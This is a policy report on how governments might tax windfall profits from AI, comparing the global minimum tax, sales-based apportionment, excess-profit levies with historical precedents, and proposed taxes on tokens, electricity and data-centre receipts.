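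According to EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026), a group with a US parent can choose to be exempt from two of these three rules, the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, for years starting in 2026. The countries in the negotiations agreed to this "side-by-side" package in January 2026, after the Trump administration threatened retaliation. The rules for 2024 and 2025 still apply to these groups, and they must still pay domestic top-up taxes wherever a country has them. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their own tax systems are strict enough, but the United States was the only one on the list when the package came out.

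The justification is that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign subsidiaries. Since 2026 it has taxed their profit at 12.6%, with a credit for 90% of the foreign tax they pay. The next table shows what happens when half of the example company's taxable profit is booked in the low-tax country.

| Tax on $0.8 trillion of taxable profit | To the United States, $ billion | To the low-tax country, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
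|---|---|---|---|
| All profit booked in the United States at 21% | 168 | 0 | 168 |
| Half booked abroad at 5%, no minimum tax | 84 | 20 | 104 |
| The same, with the US minimum tax | 116 | 20 | 136 |
| The same, with a 15% domestic top-up tax as well | 84 | 60 | 144 |

The 15% floor recovers $40 billion of the $64 billion that the company saved by moving profit, so the company still pays 86% of the original tax. But the $40 billion goes to the low-tax country, because its top-up tax applies first. The credit for that tax cancels the $32 billion that the US minimum tax would have collected. A plan to raise money for the US government therefore gets $84 billion, half of its target, while a plan that only requires the company to pay tax somewhere does fairly well.

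This is already happening on a smaller scale. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenues from the minimum tax. Guernsey's treasury lead says that fewer than 10% of multinationals are relocating because of the tax. Ireland is gaining as well.

#### Exemptions for buildings and incentives

The minimum tax excludes some of the profit of companies with real operations in a country. In 2026 the excluded amount is 9.4% of local payroll plus 7.4% of the value of local tangible assets, and both rates fall to 5% by 2033. An AI company's data centres are very valuable tangible assets, so they increase the amount it can exclude.

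If the example company puts $1 trillion of data centres, a third of its invested capital, in the low-tax country, $74 billion of its profit there is exempt from the top-up tax. This cuts the tax from $40 billion to $32.6 billion.

The January package added a second exemption, which lets a country give capped tax incentives for spending or production without triggering a top-up tax. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* gives the usual cap as 5.5% of local payroll or of depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is higher. With $200 billion of depreciation on those data centres, the low-tax country could give back $11 billion. The company would then pay $41.6 billion on $400 billion of profit, a rate of 10.4%.

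Because the credit no longer covers the whole charge, the United States, the group's home country, would collect about $13 billion in minimum tax, bringing the worldwide tax bill to $139 billion. A group based in a country with the ordinary rules would not owe this extra tax, because those rules treat the incentive as if it were tax.

#### What could weaken the floor

Much now depends on low-tax countries keeping their top-up taxes. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* points out that they cannot offer a lower rate to American groups alone, because a discriminatory top-up tax would not qualify. But a country whose investors are mostly American could drop its top-up tax. Before 2026, another government would have collected the forgone tax, but now only the US minimum tax would apply to those groups.

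That tax is weaker than it looks because it pools income from all countries, whereas the global rules work country by country, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Impact of the G7’s Pillar 2 Statement on U.S.-Parented Multinational Groups* explains. Suppose the example company earns $200 billion in a country that taxes it at 28% and $200 billion in one that does not tax it. It pays $56 billion abroad. The US charge is 12.6% of $400 billion, or $50.4 billion, and the credit is 90% of $56 billion, also $50.4 billion, so the United States collects nothing. A 15% floor in each country would have raised $30 billion from the untaxed $200 billion.

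Governments will review the arrangement by 2029 and have promised to act on serious risks. Kenneth Kies, the US Treasury's senior tax-policy official, called the review "face-saving" and wants to make the exemption permanent, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Has No Timetable for New Plan on Digital Taxes, Treasury Says* (2026). Coordination of the US minimum tax with foreign ones was also still unsettled in August, according to RSM's *After the Side-by-Side Package* (2026).

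Some American reformers want the opposite. Wamhoff (2026), in *Resilient Federal Tax Policy*, proposes a US minimum tax at least as strict as the global one, and an end to the exemption. Without the exemption, other countries would collect the difference if a later Congress cut the tax, so companies would gain little from lobbying for the cut. Clausing (2026), in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, also wants to strengthen the US corporate tax in a way that fits with international action.

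#### First results

*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper, compared multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024. Effective tax rates rose for the larger groups relative to the smaller ones, with no clear drop in investment or jobs. The OECD put the extra revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of global corporate tax receipts, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*.

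The comparison has limits for judging a windfall tax. A group with revenue near €750 million is thousands of times smaller than the example company, and may have neither its lawyers nor its mobile assets. The study also used group-wide accounts, which show how much tax each group paid but not where it booked its profit. And 2024 was before the exemption for American companies.

Using a separate model that does account for the exemption, OECD (2026) estimates that the minimum tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 23% to 45% and raise corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4% a year. The agency warns that these effects may take time. Even a 45% reduction would leave more than half of the shifting in place.

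Michel (2026), the Cato Institute's tax director, criticizes the global minimum tax in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, noting that its first year raised about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. The OECD study found that effective rates rose by 1.7 percentage points, and Michel calculates that this would eventually cut investment by about 8%. He also thinks that exempting American groups has cost little, because they already faced the US minimum tax and the measured effect of the new rules was larger when the study left them out.

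His argument about investment is weaker for a windfall, since a model that earns many times its cost would still be worth building at a 15% tax rate. His point about the exemption is stronger for the past than for the future, because a study of 2024 cannot show what low-tax countries will do once no other country can collect the difference from American groups.

The profit may also stay in America and still be taxed at less than 21%. *Weighing the risk* (Bedford, Scheibe and Williams, 2026), written by advisers at Deloitte, describes multinationals taking another look at structures that centre intellectual property in the United States. Income that a US company earns from foreign customers can qualify for a rate of about 14%. If the example company kept its AI model at home and all of its $0.4 trillion of foreign-customer profit qualified, it would owe $56 billion on that half and $140 billion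 in total, all to the United States. This is much better for the US Treasury than a foreign top-up tax, and it involves no haven.

### Taxing where the customers are

Several reforms tax profit according to where a company's sales are, because a company can quickly move a model to another subsidiary but cannot move its customers. These reforms also change which countries benefit. Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the gains from AI, points out that Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there.

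Pillar One, the OECD plan that accompanied the minimum tax, would let customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit a group earns above 10% of its revenue. For the example company, 10% of revenue is $0.4 trillion, so $1 trillion of its $1.4 trillion book profit exceeds that threshold, and customers' countries could tax $250 billion of it. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax $25 billion, which would raise $5 billion at a 20% rate.

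The plan depends on US participation because American companies would supply most of the money. Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement* cites estimates by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that US multinationals would generate about 70% of the reallocated profit and that the US government would lose $1.4 billion in one year. A windfall would increase the potential loss. If half of the example company's sales were abroad, foreign countries could tax $125 billion of its profit. If all of that profit came out of the US tax base, the United States would lose about $26 billion a year from this one company.

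In May 2026 Kies called the plan "dead". Bloomberg Tax's *EU Tax Chief Advocates Salvaging Work on OECD’s Pillar One* (2026) reports that the EU's tax commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, wanted to exhaust every possibility for salvaging it before considering an EU-wide digital services tax. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that participating countries asked the OECD in the autumn for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy.

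#### The Windfall Trust proposal

Windfall Trust would build on both pillars. Customers' countries could gradually get a larger share of the profit above the threshold, reaching 30%, 40% or even 50%, and the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable groups could rise from 15% to perhaps 25%. Countries would set their own, lower rates for smaller companies, so the system would work like a progressive income tax. Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion more a year.

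At a 25% minimum rate, the example company would owe $100 billion on the $0.4 trillion in the low-tax country, up from $60 billion now. At a 50% share, the country with a tenth of the company's customers could tax $50 billion of profit. Changing the share would change the total tax collected if the countries that gain the profit tax it at a different rate from those that lose it, although Windfall Trust says the total would not be affected. If $100 billion of profit moves from a country with a 5% rate to one with a 20% rate, the total rises by $15 billion, or by less if a minimum tax was already making up part of the gap.

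A higher floor makes staying outside the agreement more attractive. With a 15% floor, a country that taxes at 5% and has no top-up tax can save a company 10 cents per dollar of profit. With a 25% floor, it can save the company 20 cents. American groups could benefit from this while their exemption lasts. Windfall Trust concedes that US non-participation has stalled the existing deal, and presents its plan as a long-term strategy that an AI-driven crisis might make politically possible.

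It also expects companies to split up to stay in lower brackets. As with the Windfall Clause, counting subsidiaries together would not prevent a real break-up, though people who worry about concentrated power might welcome one.

#### Dividing all the profit by formula

Pillar One would leave three-quarters of the profit above its threshold, and all the profit below it, under the old transfer-pricing rules. Formula apportionment replaces those rules by adding up a group's worldwide profit and dividing it among countries according to some measure of real activity, such as sales, staff or buildings. American states already divide companies' profits among themselves this way.

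If profit were divided by sales alone, the United States would get half of the example company's $0.8 trillion profit and collect $84 billion in tax. The other $0.4 trillion would go to the countries where the foreign customers live, which would collect $80 billion at an average rate of 20%. The total would be $164 billion, almost as much as if the company had booked all its profit in the United States, and nobody would need to know what the model was worth in its early days.

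Campaigners want something similar in the tax convention that countries are negotiating at the United Nations. Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) estimates that taxing multinationals where they really operate would raise $394 billion a year. In the EU, Microsoft would pay at least €2.5 billion more and Apple €1.6 billion more. The estimate comes from an advocacy group and is more than three times what the minimum tax raised in its first year. According to the group, the EU and the United Kingdom would gain the most, but both oppose the text.

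The formula also gives companies ways to avoid tax. If it counts staff and buildings, companies have a reason to put them in low-tax countries. American states have largely moved to counting sales because each wanted to attract employers. If the formula counts sales, an AI company can sell access to its model wholesale to an independent distributor in a low-tax country, which resells it worldwide. The tax authority has to trace each sale to its final user, which is difficult when a bank in London buys access for offices in forty countries. Countries also have to agree on one formula. If the country with the data centres counts buildings and the country with the customers counts sales, both will tax some of the same profit.

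#### The destination-based cash-flow tax

A country could also act alone by adopting a destination-based cash-flow tax. Each company pays tax on its sales to customers in the country minus its costs there, including wages and the full price of new equipment. Exports are not taxed, and imports cannot be deducted. A French sales company that pays a licence fee to a subsidiary in a haven therefore saves no French tax, however large the fee, which removes the main reason to manipulate transfer prices. Because companies deduct the full price of equipment immediately, the tax also falls mostly on economic rent.

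Alan Auerbach, Michael Devereux and co-authors set out the case for a destination-based cash flow tax in 2017. Republicans in the US House of Representatives had proposed a version with a 20% rate the year before, but the party's leaders dropped it in July 2017 after retailers who depend on imports campaigned against it. Economists expected the dollar to rise enough to cancel the effect on import prices, but retailers did not want to rely on that forecast. Trade lawyers also doubted that the tax was legal under World Trade Organization rules, because companies could deduct domestic wages but not imported goods.

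A further problem for AI is that the country where a company builds and runs its systems could lose money on the tax. If half of the example company's $4 trillion of sales are in the United States, along with all its running costs and data centres, its US tax base is $2 trillion of sales less $2 trillion of running costs and $1.2 trillion of data centres, or minus $1.2 trillion. At 21%, the US government would owe the company a refund of $252 billion. Other countries would collect $420 billion on the $2 trillion of sales to their residents if they all adopted the same tax at the same rate. Total revenue, net of the US refund, would still be $168 billion.

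In 2017 the tax appealed to American budget planners partly because the United States imports more than it exports, so taxing imports and exempting exports would have raised about $1 trillion over ten years. Large exports of AI services could turn that gain into a loss. The tax would work much better for a country that buys its AI from abroad, and such a country could adopt it without waiting for the United States to act, though it might face retaliation.

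## Setting a levy on exceptional profits

Corporate income tax applies the same rate to normal returns and windfalls. A levy on exceptional profits would exempt normal returns and take a large share, perhaps half or more, of any profit above them.

*Excess Profit Taxes*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022), explains why such a levy need not change what a company builds. A company keeps investing until its next project would earn only the normal return, r. A tax at rate t on all profit raises the return that project must earn before tax to r/(1 − t), which is 20% if r is 10% and the tax is 50%. A levy on rent alone takes nothing from the project, because it earns no more than the normal return. A 50% levy leaves the company half its rent whatever it builds, so the plan that gives the most rent before the levy still gives the most after it.

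### Two ways to isolate rent

The levy can take either of two forms:

- Allowance for a normal return: levy = t × (profit before interest − r × capital)
- Cash-flow tax: levy = t × (sales − running costs − new investment)

The first formula starts from profit after depreciation and subtracts a set return on all the company's capital, borrowed or not. The second subtracts the full price of new equipment immediately and allows no deduction for interest. When the second formula gives a negative number, the government pays the company or lets it carry the loss forward with interest.

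Both methods give the same result for the earlier project that costs $100 and returns $150 a year later. With a 10% normal return and a 50% levy, the company pays half of $150 − $100 − $10 under the allowance method, which is $20. Under the cash-flow tax, the government pays the company $50 at the start and collects $75 a year later. The $50 would have grown to $55 by then, so the government is $20 ahead. On a project that returns only $110, the government gains nothing under either method.

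The cash-flow tax has the advantage that nobody needs to know r. Under the allowance method, setting r too low taxes some of the normal return, and setting it too high encourages wasteful spending, which economists call gold-plating. Suppose a company can borrow at 4% while the allowance is 10%. It borrows $100 and buys something that earns 4%, just enough to cover the interest. The purchase adds $4 to its profit and $10 to its allowance, so a 50% levy falls by $3, and a project that would otherwise only break even makes money. According to Hebous and colleagues, at least 32 countries charge a levy of this general kind on oil, gas or mining, and on average the rate starts at 25% once a project has earned a 14% return.

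### Pay for risk

Neither form is neutral unless the government shares losses as fully as gains. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood warn in their Brookings paper on public finance that this is hard in practice, and that a high profit may be compensation for the risk taken. The rent that a government can safely tax is the return investors expected beforehand, minus the return they required, but the government can measure only the actual return.

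The earlier investor in ten laboratories has nine failures, each $110 short of a normal return, and one winner whose $990 excess offsets them. A 50% levy with refunds collects $495 from the winner and pays $495 to the losers, so it raises nothing, which is correct because there was no rent. Without refunds, the investor puts in $1,000 and gets back $605.

Carrying losses forward doesn't help a laboratory that has closed, so the refunds would have to be in cash, which would be hard to defend in public. Under a 50% levy with full refunds, OpenAI would have received around $6 billion for its operating loss in the second quarter of 2026.

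A cheaper answer is to give extra relief only for money that investors put in while failure was likely. Suppose the example company raised $50 billion when its chance of success was one in ten. Those investors needed $11 back for each dollar if it succeeded, or $550 billion in total. Most of the company's $3 trillion of capital came later, when the technology already worked. The whole reward for the early risk therefore equals half of one year's excess profit, and that risk doesn't justify extra relief for the rest.

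### The levy on the example company

The example company's allowance is its $0.3 trillion normal return, and the levy then depends on the measure of profit it starts from.

| Starting point | Profit, $ trillion | Allowance, $ trillion | Excess, $ trillion | 50% levy, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book profit | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 550 |
| Taxable profit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Cash-flow tax | 0.8 | none | 0.8 | 400 |

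If the plan meant to raise $550 billion lets the company start from taxable profit, it collects about $250 billion, 45% of the target, and fails. The yield is this low because the levy mixes the two methods. The company has already deducted the full price of its data centres, and the allowance then gives it a return on the same money. A levy that permits immediate write-off should give no allowance for the amount written off, which brings the yield back to $400 billion.

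The $550 billion levy would take most of the company's spare cash. After running costs and new building, the company has $800 billion left from the year. Ordinary federal tax takes $168 billion and the levy $550 billion, which leaves $82 billion. The company could pay, but to build faster it would have to raise money from investors, and it would certainly tell Congress so.

#### Inflating the capital

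Under the allowance method, a company can also lower its levy by declaring more capital. Suppose the example company buys $1 trillion of existing patents and model licences from an affiliate not subject to the levy, a purchase that creates nothing new. Its declared capital rises to $4 trillion and its allowance to $0.4 trillion. The levy falls by $50 billion a year, to $500 billion on book profit or $200 billion on taxable profit. If the rules also let the company write off the purchase over ten years, it deducts another $0.1 trillion a year and saves another $50 billion a year.

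Hebous and colleagues consider asset values a more serious weakness now than in the world wars, when most capital was factories and machines. Using the accounts of the whole group, in which sales between its own companies cancel out, would stop a company from raising its capital by buying from an affiliate. But the company could still buy an independent start-up for $1 trillion in new shares. Group capital would then rise by $1 trillion without any cash changing hands, and most of the rent would have gone to the start-up's owners. Congress dealt with an early form of this in 1918, when it capped the amount a company could count for patents and similar assets bought with shares. A modern levy would probably have to leave out goodwill and count a purchased model at what its developer spent to make it.

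Research spending causes the opposite error because it counts as a running cost. A company that has spent $1 trillion training models may have no asset on its books for that spending, which would overstate its excess profit by $0.1 trillion each year. Drafters could count past research as capital, valued at cost and written off over a fixed period.

A company can also buy tax losses. *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, describes recent mergers that let oil companies use one company's large past tax losses to offset another's profits. If the levy allowed this, the example company could save $200 billion by buying an AI laboratory with $400 billion of unused losses.

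### What past levies collected

Governments have tried windfall levies many times. For four of them there is a forecast to compare with the result.

| Levy | Forecast | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| US crude oil windfall profit tax, 1980–88 | $393 billion | $80 billion |
| Australian minerals resource rent tax, first year | A$3 billion | about A$0.2 billion |
| UK energy profits levy, from 2022 | about £40 billion by 2028 | over £11 billion by late 2025 |
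| UK windfall tax on privatised utilities, 1997 | £5.2 billion | £5.2 billion |

The wartime taxes raised the most relative to the size of the economy. In the First World War, 22 countries adopted some kind of excess profits tax. Britain's took 80% of profit above a pre-war standard in 1918 and supplied 32% of government revenue that year. As its standard, a company could use its own earlier profits or a percentage of its capital, whichever was higher. Hebous and colleagues cite research finding that British companies' pre-tax return on shareholders' money rose from about 10% in 1910–14 to 26% in 1915–18. After tax, the return rose from 9.8% to 14.8%, so taxation took roughly two-thirds of the increase and still left owners better off than before the war. The American tax of the Second World War had rates of up to 95% and brought in about 22% of federal receipts in 1943.

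These rates weakened the incentive to control spending. At 95%, a dollar of wasteful spending costs the owners five cents, and critics after the First World War complained of extravagance. An AI company would have better uses for the money, since more research or computing power might strengthen its position after the levy ends.

#### American oil and Australian iron

The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains that the American tax was based on the price of oil rather than on profit. It took between 22.5% and 70% of the difference between a barrel's market price and a base price set by law. The buyer, usually a refiner, withheld the tax, which made it hard to avoid. The tax raised 81% of the forecast revenue in 1981, 22% in 1984 and only $15 million of an expected $52.5 billion in 1987. Most of the shortfall arose because the windfall disappeared,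 and very little came from avoidance. Oil prices fell and domestic output declined, while the base price rose with inflation. In 1981 Congress also cut the rates on newly discovered oil and exempted some small wells.

The same could happen in AI. If competing laboratories drove prices down, a levy on their profits would raise little, though customers would get much of the gain.

The US government gained even less than the $80 billion, because oil companies could deduct the windfall tax from the profit on which they paid ordinary tax. The net gain was about $38 billion. If the example company could deduct a $550 billion levy in the same way, its ordinary tax would fall by $115.5 billion.

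The oil tax also reduced American production by somewhere between 1.2% and 8%, because it applied to every barrel, whether or not it was very profitable.

Australia's minerals resource rent tax, which began in 2012, was much closer to the textbook design. It charged an effective 22.5% on iron ore and coal profits above a generous return. But mining companies could deduct the market value of their existing mines as of May 2010, in the middle of a boom, and spread that deduction over the life of the mine. They also got credit for royalties paid to state governments, and several states soon raised their royalties. The iron ore price then fell, and Parliament repealed the tax in 2014.

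Applied to AI, the deduction for existing mines would defeat the levy. If the example company could count its $15 trillion market value at the start of the year as capital, a 10% allowance would be $1.5 trillion, which is more than its whole book profit, so it would owe nothing. Market value already includes the rent that investors expect, so an allowance based on it exempts the profit the levy is meant to tax.

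#### Britain and the European Union

Britain introduced its energy profits levy in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil and gas prices. The rate began at 25% and is now 38%. The £40 billion forecast dates from November 2022, when forecasters assumed very high gas prices. In Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2025), a Treasury minister says the levy had raised more than £11 billion and was expected to raise another £8.5 billion by March 2031. The wider forecast for oil and gas revenue has also been falling. In Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025), the opposition MP Harriet Cross put the latest cut at £6.2 billion, or 40% in a year. RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* (2026) reports levy revenue of £762 million for July 2026, down from £928 million a year earlier.

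Generous relief for new investment also reduced the early receipts. For each £100 a company spent on new production, it could at first deduct £180 from the profit subject to the levy, which saved it £45. Relief under the two older oil taxes saved it another £46.25, so the government was paying about 91% of the cost. Shell said in October 2022 that it had so far paid nothing under the levy because of its investment. Relief on that scale can make sense for a government that wants more gas, but it makes the levy a poor way to collect a windfall.

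The European Union's solidarity contribution, agreed in October 2022, charged fossil-fuel companies at least 33% of any profit more than 20% above their 2018–21 average. The European Commission expected it to raise about €25 billion. Countries could choose which years to tax, set higher rates or substitute their own measures, which makes the result harder to judge. ExxonMobil sued, arguing that the EU had no power to impose the contribution. Italy's earlier levy, which estimated windfalls from companies' VAT returns, had raised less than a third of the expected €10.5 billion by the end of 2022, partly because many companies refused to pay.

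A benchmark based on past profits suits an oil company in a price spike better than an AI laboratory. A laboratory that lost money in the benchmark years would have a benchmark of zero, so the levy would treat its first ordinary profit as a windfall.

#### Norway

Norway has charged a special tax on oil profits since 1975. At the start of 2022 the rate was 56% on top of the ordinary 22% tax, for a total of 78%. Companies could deduct an extra 21% of their capital costs to protect the normal return. Later that year Norway turned the special tax into a cash-flow tax and kept the total at 78%.

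The tax has lasted partly because the government shares companies' losses. A company with no profit to deduct from could get back the tax value of its exploration losses, so the state paid most of the cost of a dry well. An official board also sets the oil price that companies must use in their tax returns, so selling cheaply to an affiliate does not lower their tax. When prices soared in 2022, the state's income from oil and gas, including its own fields and shares, reached nearly 1.3 trillion kroner, around four times the figure for 2021. Parliament did not need a new windfall tax because the existing tax already served as one. The money goes into the country's wealth fund.

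### What AI shares with oil

A few companies would owe almost all of an AI levy, so a small team of auditors could study each one closely. Companies also cannot move data centres once they have built them, and the centres need land and electricity that governments have some say over.

The rent, though, comes mostly from the model and the customers it attracts. Oil rent is tied to a place, so a company that wants it has to drill there on the owner's terms, and if it walks away, another company can take the licence. The rent from a model belongs to the firm that made it, and the firm can license the model to a subsidiary anywhere. Oil also has a published daily price, so a board can check what an affiliate paid, but the rights to a model have no such price.

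If each country charged its own levy on profit booked there, the money would mostly go where companies shift their profits. Hebous and colleagues calculated what such a levy would raise from large multinationals at existing corporate tax rates. The median investment hub, a small economy where multinationals book large profits, would gain 0.3% of GDP, compared with 0.04% for the median high-income country.

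Their alternative is to apportion the whole group's excess profit by sales. They estimate that an extra 10% charge on profit above a 10% return on assets, apportioned this way, would raise about $400 billion a year worldwide if companies did not change their behavior in response. The example company makes half its sales in the United States, so the American share of a $550 billion levy would be $275 billion. A country could also adopt this method on its own, though doing so would probably breach tax treaties.

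### When to announce it

A levy on profits already earned is very hard to avoid, because companies can no longer change those profits. Britain's 1997 tax on privatised utilities worked this way, and it raised what the government had forecast. The government took a company's average profit over its first four years after privatisation, multiplied it by nine to estimate what the business had been worth, subtracted the sale price, and charged 23% of the difference.

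The same approach would not work well on AI now, since the leading laboratories have no past profits to tax. It would also work only once. Investors who suspect that a levy is coming will allow for it, and a surprise levy gives no refunds for losses. Suppose the investor in ten laboratories thinks there is an even chance of a 50% levy on the winner. She then expects to get back about $850 on her $1,000, so she doesn't invest, even though Congress has passed nothing.

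A temporary levy announced in advance has the opposite fault. Hebous and colleagues describe a project that costs $100 and would lose $10 without a levy. If a 20% levy applies this year and ends next year, the company saves $20 by deducting the cost now and pays no levy on the later income, so it ends up $10 ahead. A one-year 50% cash-flow tax on the example company should collect $400 billion. But if the company brings forward $0.8 trillion of next year's building, it owes nothing this year, and the tax will have ended by next year. Shortages of chips and power might stop it from building that fast, and the rules could refuse a deduction until the equipment is running. Under a standing levy at a constant rate, bringing the building forward would only delay the payment.

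Temporary levies don't always end on time either. Britain's was due to expire in December 2025, but governments extended it to 2028, then 2029, then 2030. It can end sooner if prices fall far enough, and White (2026), in *Reeves Says Energy Windfall Tax May Not Apply By Late 2027*, reports that the chancellor expected it to stop applying in the last quarter of 2027. The government has already published the levy's permanent replacement, which Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation* describes as a 35% charge on revenue above set thresholds, so a company deciding today whether to develop a field can work out what it would owe in the next price spike. Hebous, in *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?*, also prefers permanent, well-designed levies to temporary ones.

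For AI, this means passing the levy while profits are still small. A charge that begins only above a very high return, like the one Korinek and Lockwood suggest, would cost the laboratories nothing today. Investors could allow for it when valuing a laboratory. Before anyone knows which investors will lose their money, the law could also give those who do a claim to relief.

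## Taxing computing power or sales of AI services

Unlike a levy on exceptional profits, a tax on computing power or AI sales does not depend on a company's profit or capital, or on the country where it books them. Suppose the example company owes a tax of 5% of its sales, or $200 billion. If it licenses its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, it still has the same customers and owes the same tax. It also owes the same tax if it spends so much on new data centres that it reports a loss, or if it has old losses or staff share options to deduct.

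Such a tax also falls on companies that have no windfall. A 5% tax would have added $850 million to Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, more than doubling it. The example company's $200 billion tax is 14% of its book profit, but the same rate would take all the profit of a company that keeps five cents of each dollar of sales.

### What officials would measure

A government can collect at any point between the factory that makes an AI chip and the person who reads the model's answer.

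| Tax on | What officials measure | Who sends the money | Easiest way to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Price of the chips | Chip maker or importer | Install the chips abroad |
| Training computation | Arithmetic operations used to create a model | Model developer | Train the model abroad |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | Utility or data-centre operator | Build abroad, or buy more efficient chips |
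| Data-centre receipts | Payments for computing | Data-centre operator | Own the centre, so that nobody pays for its use |
| Tokens | Number or value of tokens | Company selling the model | Use the model in-house |
| Sales to final users | Price of the service | Seller | Sell the AI as part of another product |

Chips are easy to count because a few companies design nearly all the advanced ones. But a chip tax raises the most money while companies are still building. If $0.7 trillion of the example company's $1.2 trillion of new spending goes on chips, a 10% tax raises $70 billion this year. In a later year with $0.2 trillion of new spending and the same share going on chips, it raises about $12 billion, even if the company is earning more than ever.

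The EU's AI Act already puts extra obligations on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training computation is a weak tax base, though, because a company can train a model in any country with enough power and then copy the finished model to wherever its customers are.

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Casar argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers, so a government could tax the same count. A token tax can be a fixed charge per token or a percentage of the price. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens is 5% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, but 50% when they cost $1. Token prices for a given quality of answer have fallen quickly, so a fixed charge would need frequent revision, while a percentage tax would adjust with the price.

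### The 2026 bills

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would make large AI companies pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that these rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise as unemployment goes above that. According to the summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt. The revenue would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

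If all the example company's sales count, it owes 3% of $4 trillion, or $120 billion. The token calculation matters only if its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which could happen if it uses many of them itself. PRIA describes the base as the market value of tokens processed, which would include in-house use. The company could then use $2 trillion worth of its own tokens, equal to half its sales, before it owed anything more. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, describes the base as the value of tokens that companies sell, which would exclude in-house use.

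Tying the rate to unemployment makes the tax a kind of insurance. The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, points out that it will raise little if predictions of mass job loss are wrong. But people who lose their work to AI and then retire early or live on a spouse's income do not count as unemployed under U-4, so the rate could stay low while people lost their wages.

Wyden's draft plan, released for comment as Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would end three tax advantages for new data centres, including the immediate write-off, and add a tax on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States at a "low single-digit rate". The operator, meaning the company that runs the centre and can sell its services, would pay the new tax even if another company owns the building. Small corporate IT departments and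 small local operators would mostly be exempt. For all but the largest operators, equipment installed before 2024 would reduce the bill, so the operator of a centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less.

A company that runs its own model in its own data centre has no receipts from the centre. The staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts by adding a profit markup typical of the technology industry to the centre's costs, including part of the cost of buildings and equipment. The operator would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher. The rule would cover operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also cover a centre that does more than half its work for one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services.

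Suppose the example company's data centres are all in the United States and cost it $0.6 trillion a year to run, plus $0.6 trillion of depreciation. With a 20% markup, its minimum receipts are $1.44 trillion, and a 3% tax raises $43 billion. Without the minimum it might owe nothing. But the minimum is based on what the centres cost and leaves out the rent the company earns from its model, so the company would owe the same $43 billion if competition had wiped out that rent.

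Representative Andrea Salinas's proposed *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would make each data centre with a capacity above 1 megawatt pay one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, including power it generates on site, according to her office. Five funds would share the money equally, for conservation, housing, hazardous-waste clean-up, highways and energy technology. Salinas expects $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used that much in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now.

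The tax would still raise far too little to share a windfall. If the example company ran 60 gigawatts of data centres around the clock, it would use about 526 billion kilowatt-hours a year and owe $5.3 billion, or 0.1% of its sales. To raise $200 billion, the rate would have to be 38 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four times what American industry usually pays for electricity.

Virginia already has a tax like this, the *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), which charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. It also covers power that operators generate themselves, so they cannot avoid it by building their own plants (Donnellan, 2026, *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*). But the state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest, so revenue stops growing once the industry uses about 54.5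 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which operators valued at $1.94 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

### How companies could shrink the tax base

Companies may respond to a tax on data centres by building abroad, and a higher rate makes this more likely. By Donnellan's figures, a 100-megawatt centre running at 90% of capacity owes Virginia $8.7 million a year. Such a centre can cost $4 billion or more with its AI chips, so few companies would move one for that reason alone. At 38 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would owe $300 million a year, and many companies would move. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff leave open how to treat foreign centres that serve American customers, and suggest that American technical leads and other barriers might keep companies from moving. They would cover data centres in space through a withholding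 tax on payments from American customers.

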